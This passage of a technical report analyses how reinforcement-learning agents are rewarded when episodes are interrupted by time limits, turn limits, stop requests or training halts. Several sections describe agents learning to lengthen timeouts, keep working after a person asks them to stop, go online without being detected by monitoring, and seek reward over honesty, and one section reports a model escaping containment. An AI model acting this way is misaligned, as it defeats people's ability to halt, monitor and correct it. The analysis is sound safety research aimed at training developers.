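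Some methods learn even when every attempt in a group gets zero reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) recommends giving every success an advantage of +1 and everything else −1, without subtracting the group's mean. In one run with four attempts per task, mean subtraction had produced no update for 69% of the logged groups, and the fixed rule scored 45.4 percentage points higher. With eight attempts per task, the difference was about four points. Under the fixed rule, if all eight attempts in a group are interrupted, each gets an advantage of −1, and training moves the agent away from whatever it did in them.

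### One attempt that gets past the interruption

Now suppose the time limit stops seven of eight attempts, but the agent gets past it in the eighth and succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that got past the limit | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| Each of the seven interrupted ones | 0 | −0.125 | −0.38 |

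Some programs use G − 1 instead of G when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.

In the evenly split group earlier, each of the four successes had an advantage of +1 with division by the standard deviation and +0.5 without it. A lone success therefore gets 2.65 times as much reinforcement as each of those four with the division, and 1.75 times as much without it. Subtracting the mean already gives rare successes more reinforcement, and the division increases the difference.

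The advantage applies to everything the agent did in the successful attempt, however it got past the limit. The agent may have worked faster, lengthened the timeout, or been lucky enough to get an idle server. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. If the agent was lucky, its actions will do no better than others in later groups, and the effect will average out. But if it lengthened the timeout and this reliably works, that action will keep appearing in successful attempts, and training will reinforce it each time.

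A behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it. If the agent lengthens the timeout in one attempt out of 1,000, it will do so about 100 times in a run of 100,000 attempts, and about 0.8% of groups of eight will include such an attempt. If the rate is one in a million, the behaviour will probably never occur during the run. Rad and colleagues show that this kind of training cannot create a behaviour whose initial probability is zero, and Soubki and colleagues found the same in a simulation.

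Once a rare behaviour occurs, its growth can accelerate, because each increase in its probability gives training more examples to reinforce. On a task where nothing else succeeds, the average push is proportional to how often the behaviour occurs. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this push three times as strong with groups of eight and about four times as strong with groups of 16.

Most training programs limit how far one update can change the probability of a token, which slows this growth. The *DAPO* paper gives the example of a 20% limit, under which an update stops raising a token's probability once it has gone from 1% to 1.2%. Bian and colleagues point out that very large advantages quickly reach such a limit, so an advantage of 2.65 may not change behaviour 2.65 times as much as an advantage of 1.

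Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much weight each task gets. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that the simplest policy gradient maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p). This function is steepest when p is near 0 or 1, so a small improvement raises the objective more on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

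Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the completion pressure towards tasks on which interruption is almost certain. For example, suppose half of all completed attempts succeed on each of two tasks, and a limit stops 20% of the attempts at one and 90% at the other. Their success rates are then 40% and 5%. The pressure would be the same on both tasks without the division, but with it, and with groups of eight, the pressure is about 1.3 times as strong on the heavily interrupted task. The ratio would approach 2.2 in very large groups.

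Bian and colleagues saw the effects of very large advantages when they trained with groups of 16 answers. The largest advantage was 3.75, the value for a single success among 16 when the standard deviation is calculated with G − 1. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's halved this to 1.88. Accuracy on one set of competition problems fell below 5% in the middle of training with group-level division but stayed above 10% with batch-level division. They measured the stability of training rather than any tendency to avoid cut-offs, but batch-level division would also reduce the extra reinforcement of a lone attempt that got past a limit.

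### Using a learned critic instead of a group average

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained an agent with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, for more than 300 turns on some tasks. They made one attempt per task in each round of training, so there was no group to average over, and a critic of the same size supplied the baseline. With a single reward at the end and no discounting of later rewards, as in their program, the advantage of each token simplifies to:

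advantage = final reward − the critic's prediction at that point

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 at the start of a coding task and 0.8 once the agent has found the bug, and then a time limit ends the episode with a reward of 0. The early actions get an advantage of −0.4 and the later ones −0.8, whereas a group average would have given them all the same advantage. A critic therefore penalises an interruption most heavily at the points where the agent seemed closest to success. If the critic instead predicts 0.1 because the limit is close, and the agent gets past it and succeeds, the actions at that point get +0.9. This can help training single out the action that got the agent past the limit.

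The critic does not change the completion pressure, which is still m under zero scoring. The critic's prediction depends only on what happened before an action, so subtracting it does not change the average direction of learning. Random interruptions still cancel out for the same reason.

When limits stop every attempt at a task, even a single interrupted attempt produces an update at first, as long as the critic predicted a reward above 0. As the critic learns that such attempts always earn 0, its predictions fall and the updates shrink until there is almost none, as in a group of zeros. If the agent then succeeds before reaching a limit, its actions get an advantage close to +1, without the boost from dividing by a group's small standard deviation.

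Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO on the same tasks, and their agent solved 46 of 89 test tasks after both 10 and 20 updates. With the critic, the success rate rose from 49.4% to 64.0% over the full training run. They attribute GRPO's weaker result partly to groups with equal rewards, although two early checkpoints are weak evidence of what GRPO would eventually have achieved. Neither run used zero scoring. The reward was based on the number of tests passed, and the program ran the tests even when a limit had ended the episode, so k could be above 0.

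*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists three problems with critics: heavy memory use, unstable training and biased predictions in long tasks with few rewards. In one run by Yang and colleagues, an untrained critic was so inaccurate that subtracting its predictions made the updates noisier for about half of the recorded steps. They solved this by training the critic in advance, but in smaller experiments, better predictions did not lead to higher rewards. They explain that if most attempts at hard tasks earn the same 0, predicting this more accurately does not help identify which attempts came closer to succeeding.

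Slow attempts are also easier to cancel when each task has only one attempt, because no group has to wait for them. In one step, Yang and colleagues' program cancelled 48 of 561 attempts once enough others were complete. Like dropping other episodes, cancelling slow attempts favours tasks and strategies that finish quickly. A critic can also supply the estimate of future reward that Pardo and colleagues used instead of a 0 at each cut-off.

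## Checking whether training contains interruptions the agent can affect

Completion pressure can only reinforce actions that make a difference to c, the completion probability, in the episodes used for training. For training to teach an agent directly to avoid some kind of interruption, three conditions must hold:

1. Interruptions of that kind occur in training.
2. Some action available to the agent changes how likely they are, or what effect they have.
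3. The agent sometimes takes that action.

### Why each condition is necessary

Suppose a share s of training episodes contains a stop request, and the agent continues working in a share q of these. If continuing earns g more reward on average than stopping, it adds s·q·g to the agent's average reward. When stopping earns 0, g is the chance that the agent finishes the work by continuing, multiplied by the average reward when it does.

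Training changes q by shifting the odds between the two responses. A small increase in the logarithm of those odds raises q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the push towards carrying on is:

push = s · g · q · (1 − q)

If training contains no stop requests, s is 0. If nothing the agent does can delay or weaken the halt, g is 0. If the agent always stops, q is 0. Any one of these makes the push zero, however large m − k is.

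The push can also be very small without being zero. If one episode in 1,000 contains a stop request, the agent carries on in 1% of those episodes, and carrying on earns an extra 0.5 in reward, the push is about 0.000005. By comparison, if the agent has a useful habit, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code, in half of all episodes, and the habit raises the success rate by five percentage points, the push is 0.0125, about 2,500 times as strong.

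Whether the second condition holds depends on how the halt works. If a program outside the sandbox kills the episode without warning, the agent can do nothing about it. A stop request that arrives as a message usually leaves the agent free to make another tool call. In an intermediate case, the program waits for the current command to finish, and an agent that anticipated the request could submit its work first and have it graded.

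The third condition is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any response some small probability. The only behaviour training cannot reinforce is one that never occurs, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues.

Developers can estimate q before training by sending stop requests in trial episodes. If the agent stops in all of 300 trials, its true rate of carrying on could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The rate can change during training, so developers would need to repeat the trials with later versions of the model.

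The formula covers only what the agent learns from stop requests. The same weights produce the agent's behaviour in every situation, so training on other episodes can change q even when s is 0.

### How many examples a training run contains

A run with 512 episodes per update and 500 updates has 256,000 episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contains a stop request, the run has 256 such episodes. If the agent tries to avoid being stopped in 1% of these, the run contains about 2.6 attempts. The table extends the calculation to other rates.

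| Share of episodes interrupted | Interrupted episodes | Examples at 0.1% avoidance | Examples at 1% | Examples at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 256 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,560 | 2.6 | 26 | 256 |
| 1 in 5 | 51,200 | 51 | 512 | 5,120 |

The last row is roughly the rate at which limits cut off episodes early in the *SWE-Master* training. A single run can therefore contain hundreds of attempts to get past a turn limit but hardly any to get past an interruption by a person.

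With an average of 2.6 examples, there is about an 8% chance that the run contains none. Some of the examples that do occur will fail anyway, because the agent carries on but doesn't fix the bug. For comparison, in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the small model that learned to follow wrong suggestions gave 12,800 answers during training, and every prompt contained a suggestion.

Episodes in which the agent obeys also make stopping less likely. Suppose the other attempts at each task average 0.5. The 253 or so episodes in which the agent stopped then get advantages of about −0.5, and each makes stopping slightly less likely. But if the agent already stops 99% of the time, each of these episodes moves the odds of stopping only 1/99 as far as an episode with an equally large advantage in which the agent carried on. All 253 together have about as much effect as 2.6 episodes in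 which it carried on.

So few examples could still matter in some circumstances:

- **The agent starts with a higher rate of avoidance.** If it carries on after 30% of stop requests, the run contains 77 examples instead of 2.6, and the initial push is 21 times as strong. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the behaviours a model brings from earlier training shape what reinforcement learning then amplifies.
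- **All attempts at a task meet the same stop request.** The 256 episodes then form 32 groups of eight, and two or three of these groups will contain an attempt at avoidance. If that attempt succeeds while the other seven earn 0, it gets the large advantage of a lone success, +2.65.
- **Avoidance is part of a broader habit.** An agent may learn to disregard any message that arrives in the middle of a task, because most such messages are irrelevant warnings. Every episode with a useless warning then strengthens the habit, and stop requests need not be common.

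Developers should also count the examples across runs. Ten runs of this size, each starting from the model the last one produced, contain about 26 examples in total.

### Halts of whole training jobs

People also interrupt episodes by halting an entire training job. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Under its new procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine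 the agent's tool use and its available reasoning.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) links another pause, in September, to an internal research model that found a gap in a network filter and escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. The kill switch's failure does not by itself show that the model interfered with it.

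In November, OpenAI set out its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a separate mechanism can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

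OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how it scores the episodes that such a halt cuts short, or whether they enter a training update. The agent learns nothing from unfinished episodes if the training program discards them, but a single halt could produce many zeros if the program scores them 0. In the example run, a halt with 512 episodes in progress would interrupt twice as many episodes as all the stop requests combined. But if staff halt the job for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, these zeros favour no strategy on average, as with random hardware faults.

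The second condition can easily hold when the agent's own actions trigger the halt. Suppose a program ends an episode with a reward of 0 whenever monitoring detects internet access. This discourages the agent from accessing the internet, as the developers intend, but an agent that does so undetected also avoids the 0. Staying offline and going online undetected both raise c, and the reward alone does not distinguish them. Fortune reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Whether halted episodes earn a 0 can also affect whether models learn to hide what they do.

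A slow halt may come too late to affect an episode's reward. The August procedure allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, which updates the model every 11.6 minutes, an hour is enough for five updates. The episode that triggered the alarm could have finished, earned its normal reward and been used in one of them. OpenAI's timings may be quite different, but anyone investigating an incident should check whether the episodes involved had already been used for training.

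In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Such documentation would be a natural place to record how halted episodes were scored and how many there were.

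### When training contains limits but no stop requests

The harder case is a run in which nobody sends a stop request, but limits on turns and time interrupt many episodes. Training then pushes the agent to avoid the limits and gives it no direct experience of being asked to stop. Its response to such a request depends partly on how it learned to deal with the limits.

What an agent learns from limits may carry over to stop requests to some extent, partly because both have the same consequence under zero scoring. The agent may learn a general tendency to finish the task whatever stands in the way, instead of a separate response to each obstacle, and that tendency would also apply to a person's message.

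Some techniques for getting around automatic limits would also work against a person's request to stop. For example, an agent that runs its tests in the background to avoid a command timeout may leave them running after a person has asked it to halt. It could do this just by continuing to work in the way that training rewarded, without any general tendency to resist people.

On the other hand, limits are impersonal and predictable. A turn counter does not send messages or requests, or react to what the agent does. An agent usually avoids reaching the limit by working faster, taking fewer turns and submitting as soon as the tests pass. Learning to do this does not help it resist a stop request.

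A stop request is also an instruction, and in most training tasks an agent earns reward by following instructions. To the agent, a stop request may therefore resemble the user's original request more than a turn limit. If so, training on ordinary tasks could make the agent more likely to stop when asked, even though turn limits are common.

These arguments concern different behaviours, and the same training run can teach several of them:

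| What the agent learned under limits | Likely effect when a person asks it to stop |
|---|---|
| Takes fewer turns and submits sooner | None, except that it may finish before the request arrives |
| Skips optional checks | None on stopping, although the work may be worse |
| Runs slow commands in the background | Some processes may continue after the agent has stopped |
| Ignores warnings in tool outputs | It may miss or disregard a request that appears in the same place |
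| Lengthens a timeout or edits a limit | It may treat other controls as obstacles that it can change |

The last two rows are the more worrying. Developers can look for these cases by reading successful episodes that approached or passed a limit and noting how the agent finished. If it nearly always worked faster, there is less reason to expect trouble with stop requests, but the case for carry-over is considerably stronger if it often changed the limit.

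Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment provides some evidence that a habit can extend beyond the cases where it was useful. But its training and testing prompts were very similar, whereas a turn limit and a message from a person have much less in common.

### Which traits spread during training

An agent could also carry over a more general tendency from limits to stop requests, such as doing whatever it believes will score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in several versions of OpenAI's o3 model (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). The versions were saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

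Their method changes what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used a particular style, f:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

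In both cases, the other party prefers whatever the grader does not. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that the average gap over 14 coding evaluations tended to grow during training. When neither party was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to any authority.

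Another of their tests is closer to the situation of an agent that someone has asked to stop. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 samples per case.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
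| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the late version, the belief that the grader rewards completion left the rate close to its level before the model read any documents, so nearly all of the change came from the belief that it rewards honesty. This suggests but does not prove that the late version already behaved as if the grader rewarded completion. The early version's results are harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered the rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

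If an agent behaves in this way, its response to a stop request depends on how it expects the grader to score unfinished work. Repeated zeros for running out of turns could teach it to expect a 0 for unfinished work, so it might keep working after a stop request even if it had never received one before. The three conditions would not prevent this, because they concern only direct learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode. Such an agent would have no reason to resist a request that arrived after it had submitted its work, and it would stop at once if it believed that stopping scored well.

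The promise test did not involve stopping, and its results may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The effect did not appear. This does not refute the original finding, because Olmo 3 and o3 are different models with different training, but it does show that such training need not make a model a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation. A model might think about graders when fixing code in a familiar sandbox but not in an ordinary conversation.

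Training a model to cheat on tests also increased the gap. The average gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. By analogy, an agent that has learned to tamper with its time limits may be more likely to resist other interruptions than one that has only learned to work quickly, but the experiment did not test this.

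The variety of the training tasks may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and plotting the variety needed against the initial rarity on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line.

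Zero scoring for unfinished work could be one of the few rules that varied tasks share. A trick for lengthening the timeout in one sandbox is useless in the next, but the agent can expect unfinished work to earn nothing in any of them. More varied training could therefore give us less reason to expect carry-over of specific tricks and more reason to expect carry-over through reward-seeking.

Predictions of this kind have a poor record so far. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* by megasilverfist (2026) describes a contest in which entrants predicted how training a model to have more or less of one behavioural tendency would change its other tendencies, across 24 tendencies. Scores were rank correlations between prediction and result, with a practical maximum of 0.85. The best score was 0.30 or 0.36, depending on how the organisers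 counted blank answers. The models learned from example responses, so the figures may not transfer exactly to reinforcement learning. Still, developers who find no stop requests in their logs can rule out direct learning from such requests, but they should put little trust in any prediction, reassuring or alarming, about what the agent has carried over from limits.

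## Setting the episode length

The horizon, the maximum number of steps in an episode, affects how many interruptions a training run contains and how hard it is to identify which actions led to the reward. A higher turn limit lets more attempts finish, but it also leaves more time for a fault or a person to interrupt them.

### Risk that builds up with each step

If every step carries the same small risk h of an interruption, as in the earlier comparison of a quick and a careful approach, an episode of n steps completes with probability:

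c = (1 − h)ⁿ

Under zero scoring, removing the risk would raise the average reward by m·(1 − c). The table gives the results for h = 0.001 and m = 0.6, along with the gain from lowering h by only a tenth.

| Steps | c | Gain from removing the risk | Gain from a tenth less risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.980 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 0.819 | 0.109 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.023 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.596 | 0.003 |

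The completion pressure is 0.6 in every row, but longer episodes leave more room for c to rise. The last column is closer to training, which changes behaviour a little at a time. The gain from a small reduction in risk is largest in episodes of about 1/h steps, here 1,000. In much longer episodes, almost no episodes complete, with or without the reduction. Doing the same work in a tenth fewer steps gains almost exactly as much as cutting the risk by a tenth, so the reward does not favour resisting interruptions over working faster.

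This assumes that the risk accumulates with episode length and that m stays the same. Longer tasks are usually harder, which lowers m and therefore the gain. If a fault instead affects one episode in 50 regardless of length, for example because the sandbox fails to start, the gain from removing it is 0.012 at both 20 and 1,000 steps. A turn limit follows neither pattern, because it carries no risk until the last permitted turn and raising it makes truncation rarer. Random server crashes and interruptions by people who notice a problem come closer to a constant risk, though often per minute instead of per step.

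### Early and late stops

When the only reward comes at the end, an agent can lose much more expected reward by stopping late than by stopping early. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, at the start, and rises to 0.90 if nothing has gone wrong by the time ten steps remain. An agent that obeys a stop request at that point gives up about 2.5 times as much expected reward as it would have at the start, so its incentive to continue is also about 2.5 times as strong.

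This depends on the agent knowing that its work is on track. Only 40% of attempts get through the first 90 steps without a failure, and the other 60% lose no reward if stopped. Averaged over all attempts, the loss is still 0.37. A coding agent can often check its progress by running the tests. Training may therefore teach it to accept a stop when the work is going badly and to carry on when it has nearly finished. An evaluation that sends stop requests only early in the task would miss this behavior.

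### One reward for thousands of tokens

Longer episodes make the reward a weaker and noisier signal about any single action. In a task where every step must succeed and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so, making one step perfect raises the success rate by 0.9 percentage points if there are ten steps. With 100 steps, it adds only 0.4 points, and results vary more between attempts. Detecting the improvement at two standard errors would take about 8,000 attempts with it and 8,000 without it in the ten-step task, and about 136,000 of each in the 100-step task.

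This problem is much smaller for actions that have a large effect on the reward. Ignoring a stop request ten steps from the end raises the chance of a reward of 1 from zero to 90%, a difference large enough to detect in a handful of attempts. Long episodes may therefore slow an agent in learning to work carefully more than in learning to resist being stopped.

Some programs average the update over the tokens in each episode, which dilutes even decisive actions. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* when they trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions using text and images from the web. With averaging, a 50-token command makes up 1% of the update from a 5,000-token episode but only 0.1% of the update from a 50,000-token one. Averaging also shrinks the penalty per token as an episode gets longer, which can encourage longer failed attempts. Lamb, Golinski and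 colleagues (2026) removed the division by length for this reason in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Episodes that hit a token limit are among the longest, so averaging reduces the effect of each of their actions the most.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training with GRPO, starting both versions from the same points in a coding task. The trained version solved more tasks overall but took the better next action in only 46.8% of cases. Just after a deliberately inserted mistake, it did better in 67.3% of cases. Training had mainly improved its ability to recover from errors, a pattern consistent with weak credit for single actions.

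One remedy is to score each turn separately. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. If d is the remaining gap (the average negative log-probability of the answer, plus a small constant), the credit for a tool call is:

credit = log(d before the call / d after the call)

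A search that halves the gap earns 0.69, a useless one earns 0, and a misleading one earns less than 0. The total credit depends only on the first and last gap, so the agent cannot earn more by padding the episode with searches. The training program shares credit across three neighbouring turns and adds it, with a weight of 0.2, to the usual group-relative advantage.

In one failed attempt, the agent had to find out how many of three women shared a surname. Its first search received +2.31. In its seventh call, the agent looked for the name on an incomplete page, found nothing, and wrongly concluded that none of the women had it. That call received −4.05. Plain GRPO would have given both calls the same penalty.

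The table shows scores on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure facts in a fixed collection of documents, and averages over four search benchmarks.

| Model | Test | Outcome reward only | With turn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | BrowseComp-Plus | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | Average of four | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| 30 billion parameters | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 42.6 |
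| 30 billion parameters | Average of four | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The gains depend on how far the credit reaches. At the longest reach that Tao and colleagues tried, the smaller model scored 28.9, below plain GRPO. The method also requires a short, known answer, so it does not apply directly to code patches.

Assigning credit turn by turn could strengthen what an agent learns from an interruption. *TRACE* counts part of the final outcome a second time in the credit for the last three turns. If an interrupted episode had an advantage of −1, its last turn would get about −1.32 before any credit for progress, so training would most strongly discourage whatever the agent was doing when it was interrupted.

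### What discounting would change

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a success worth 1 counts as 0.37 after 100 steps. Scoring interrupted episodes as zero has the same effect on the average reward when the risk of interruption is constant. If each step carries a risk h, an n-step episode that would earn m on average without interruptions earns m·(1 − h)ⁿ. This equals the discounted reward with γ = 1 − h, so both discounting and zero scoring favour short solutions.

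Discounting reduces the benefit of preventing interruptions in long episodes. With γ = 0.999, removing the interruption risk raises the expected reward by 0.139 instead of 0.379 in a 1,000-step episode, while the gain in a 20-step episode hardly changes. Discounting also widens the difference in expected reward lost between early and late stops. In the 100-step task, γ = 0.99 lowers the expected reward from 0.37 to 0.13 at the start, but only from 0.90 to 0.82 when ten steps remain.

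Discounting does not change a reward of 0, so it gives an agent no reason to delay an interruption it cannot avoid. A reward of −1 would give the agent a reason to delay, because discounting makes later penalties smaller.

Lamb and colleagues do not discount rewards, so in their training any pressure to finish an episode early comes from the budget. The *TRACE* program uses a discount factor of 0.8, but only to decide how much credit earlier turns receive.

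### Current lengths and staged limits

Training episodes now range from a few dozen turns to several hours. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained KLong, a 106-billion-parameter agent near the upper end of this range, to reproduce research papers. A full attempt can take about 12 hours.

| Agent | Limit in training | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Search agents, Tao and colleagues | 60 tool turns, 48,000 tokens | Not reported here |
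| Research agent, Tai and colleagues | 75 tool turns, 128,000 tokens of context | 22 tool calls late in training |
| KLong, Liu and colleagues | 6 hours in the last stage | 733 turns and 8.9 hours in tests before reinforcement learning |
| Qwen 3.6, Wang and colleagues | Time limits | 1.93 hours |
| Qwen 3.8, Wang and colleagues | Longer time limits | 700,000 tokens |

With a risk of one interruption per 1,000 turns, an episode of 22 turns would be cut short about 2% of the time and one of 733 turns about 52% of the time. Running attempts in groups makes the wait even longer, because each group has to wait for its longest attempt. With Qwen 3.6, the longest of 16 attempts at a task took 2.96 hours on average, and 9.5% of tasks had an attempt of at least four hours. With the larger Qwen 3.8, 61.1% of tasks had an attempt that long.

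Developers often start with a low limit and raise it. KLong's reinforcement learning used timeouts of two, four and then six hours. The model's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 55.92 before this training to 57.29, 58.65 and 62.59 after the three stages. Each stage also added more training, so these results do not show how much of the gain came from the longer timeout. Earlier training on example episodes had already raised the number of turns from 115 to 733.

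Zero scoring would have been useless in this set-up because when a task takes 12 hours and the timeout is two hours, most episodes end at the timeout and nearly every reward would be 0. Instead, a judge model scored whatever code the agent had written by then. Wang and colleagues also score unfinished projects, because giving every partial attempt the same failing score hides differences in progress.

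Tai and colleagues allowed 25 tool turns in the first five training steps, 50 in the next ten and 75 in the last ten. They argue that a weak agent wastes most of a large turn allowance. Unsuccessful attempts did use more tool calls on average than successful ones at every step they plotted. The average number of calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five, well below the limit. Collecting episodes took 14.8 minutes per step in the first stage and an average of 25.3 minutes per step afterwards.

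In a separate run with a 75-turn limit from the start, results were at first about the same as with 25 turns, then got worse. This supports starting with a low limit to save computing time, but it is weaker evidence that the schedule makes a better agent, because the agent in that run also learned from a stronger teacher model. In another experiment, prolonged guidance from that teacher was followed by a decline even with a 25-turn limit.

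### Telling the agent what remains

An agent has little chance to plan for a limit it cannot observe. Pardo and colleagues showed in 2017 that a time limit then appears to the agent as a random chance of ending, because situations that differ only in the time left look identical. In one of their toy tasks, a jump earns 1 point and every step after it loses 1, so the best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent cannot learn to do without information about the time.

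In another task, a driver stuck behind a slow queue can wait or make a risky attempt to overtake. The agent that was given the remaining time adapted its choice to the time and distance left, while the others learned a fixed mix of safe and risky moves for each position. Showing an agent its time limit can therefore also encourage it to take risks near the end. A coding agent, for example, might skip the last tests.

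A language-model agent can count the turns in its own transcript, which is enough to keep track of a turn limit that never changes. It usually cannot see a clock or count tokens reliably. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that requires no further training and adds the used and remaining tool budget to the prompt at every round.

Telling an agent its budget may not be enough to keep it within that budget. The untrained models that Lamb and colleagues tested saw their total and remaining budget at every turn, yet with 36 steps the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 37% of tasks within budget and the 4-billion-parameter model 19%. A capable agent is also not necessarily good at judging its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they would need to finish, and found a correlation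 of only about 0.35 between ability and budget-awareness.

Lamb and colleagues then trained agents under varying budgets and compared several ways to score an overrun. The table shows how far each method fell, on average, below the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

| What happens at the budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| The program stops the episode | 7.56 |
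| The episode continues but earns 0 | 3.33 |
| The episode continues but earns −1 | 6.00 |

Letting the episode continue keeps the actions beyond the budget in the training data, so training can discourage them, but it takes more computing time. The score of −1 generally kept agents within budget most reliably, though it may have made them too hesitant near the limit. Each setting used only one random seed.

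The trained agents avoided running out of steps partly by doing more in each one. Three of the agents made about 1.9 calls to other programs per step when they had ten steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step regardless of the step limit. Doing more per step is a harmless way to avoid a limit, but the simulated tasks were not designed to test whether an agent would tamper with one.

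A fixed limit in training can also leave an agent poorly prepared for a shorter one. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a coding task in at least one of eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised this rate from 48.3% to 59.0% when the model had the full ten turns, but lowered it from 34.0% to 29.2% when the model had a quarter of the turns.

Their alternative, BudgetMix, draws a turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full limit for each group of attempts, states the total and remaining turns in the prompt, and gives 0 to attempts that run out of turns. In the same test, it reached 61.2% with all the turns and 38.1% with a quarter of them. Across four kinds of task and three training algorithms, it beat fixed-limit training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at 25% of the full limit, 5.3 at 50% and 4.0 at 75%. Giving 0 to interrupted attempts can therefore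 teach useful planning when the limit varies and the agent knows what it is.

Developers can also remove explicit budget tracking partway through training. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a search agent trained this way that adapts to budgets not used in training.

### Choosing a limit

Developers can compare possible limits by running one trial batch with a generous limit and recording the length, stop condition and reward of every attempt. For each lower limit, they treat every attempt longer than that limit as interrupted and recompute c and m. The table shows a made-up example with 1,000 attempts and a trial limit of 200 turns.

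| Limit | Finished | Succeeded | c | m | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 turns | 500 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| 100 turns | 750 | 410 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.410 |
| 150 turns | 870 | 446 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.446 |
| 200 turns | 930 | 458 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.458 |

The completion pressure, m, falls only from 0.60 to 0.49, but the benefit of getting past the limit falls much faster. Of the attempts that a 50-turn limit would stop, 32% succeed if they can use 200 turns, compared with 9% of those that a 150-turn limit would stop. A 150-turn limit would therefore give the agent much less reason to get around it than a 50-turn limit, and would lower average reward by only 0.012 compared with a 200-turn limit.

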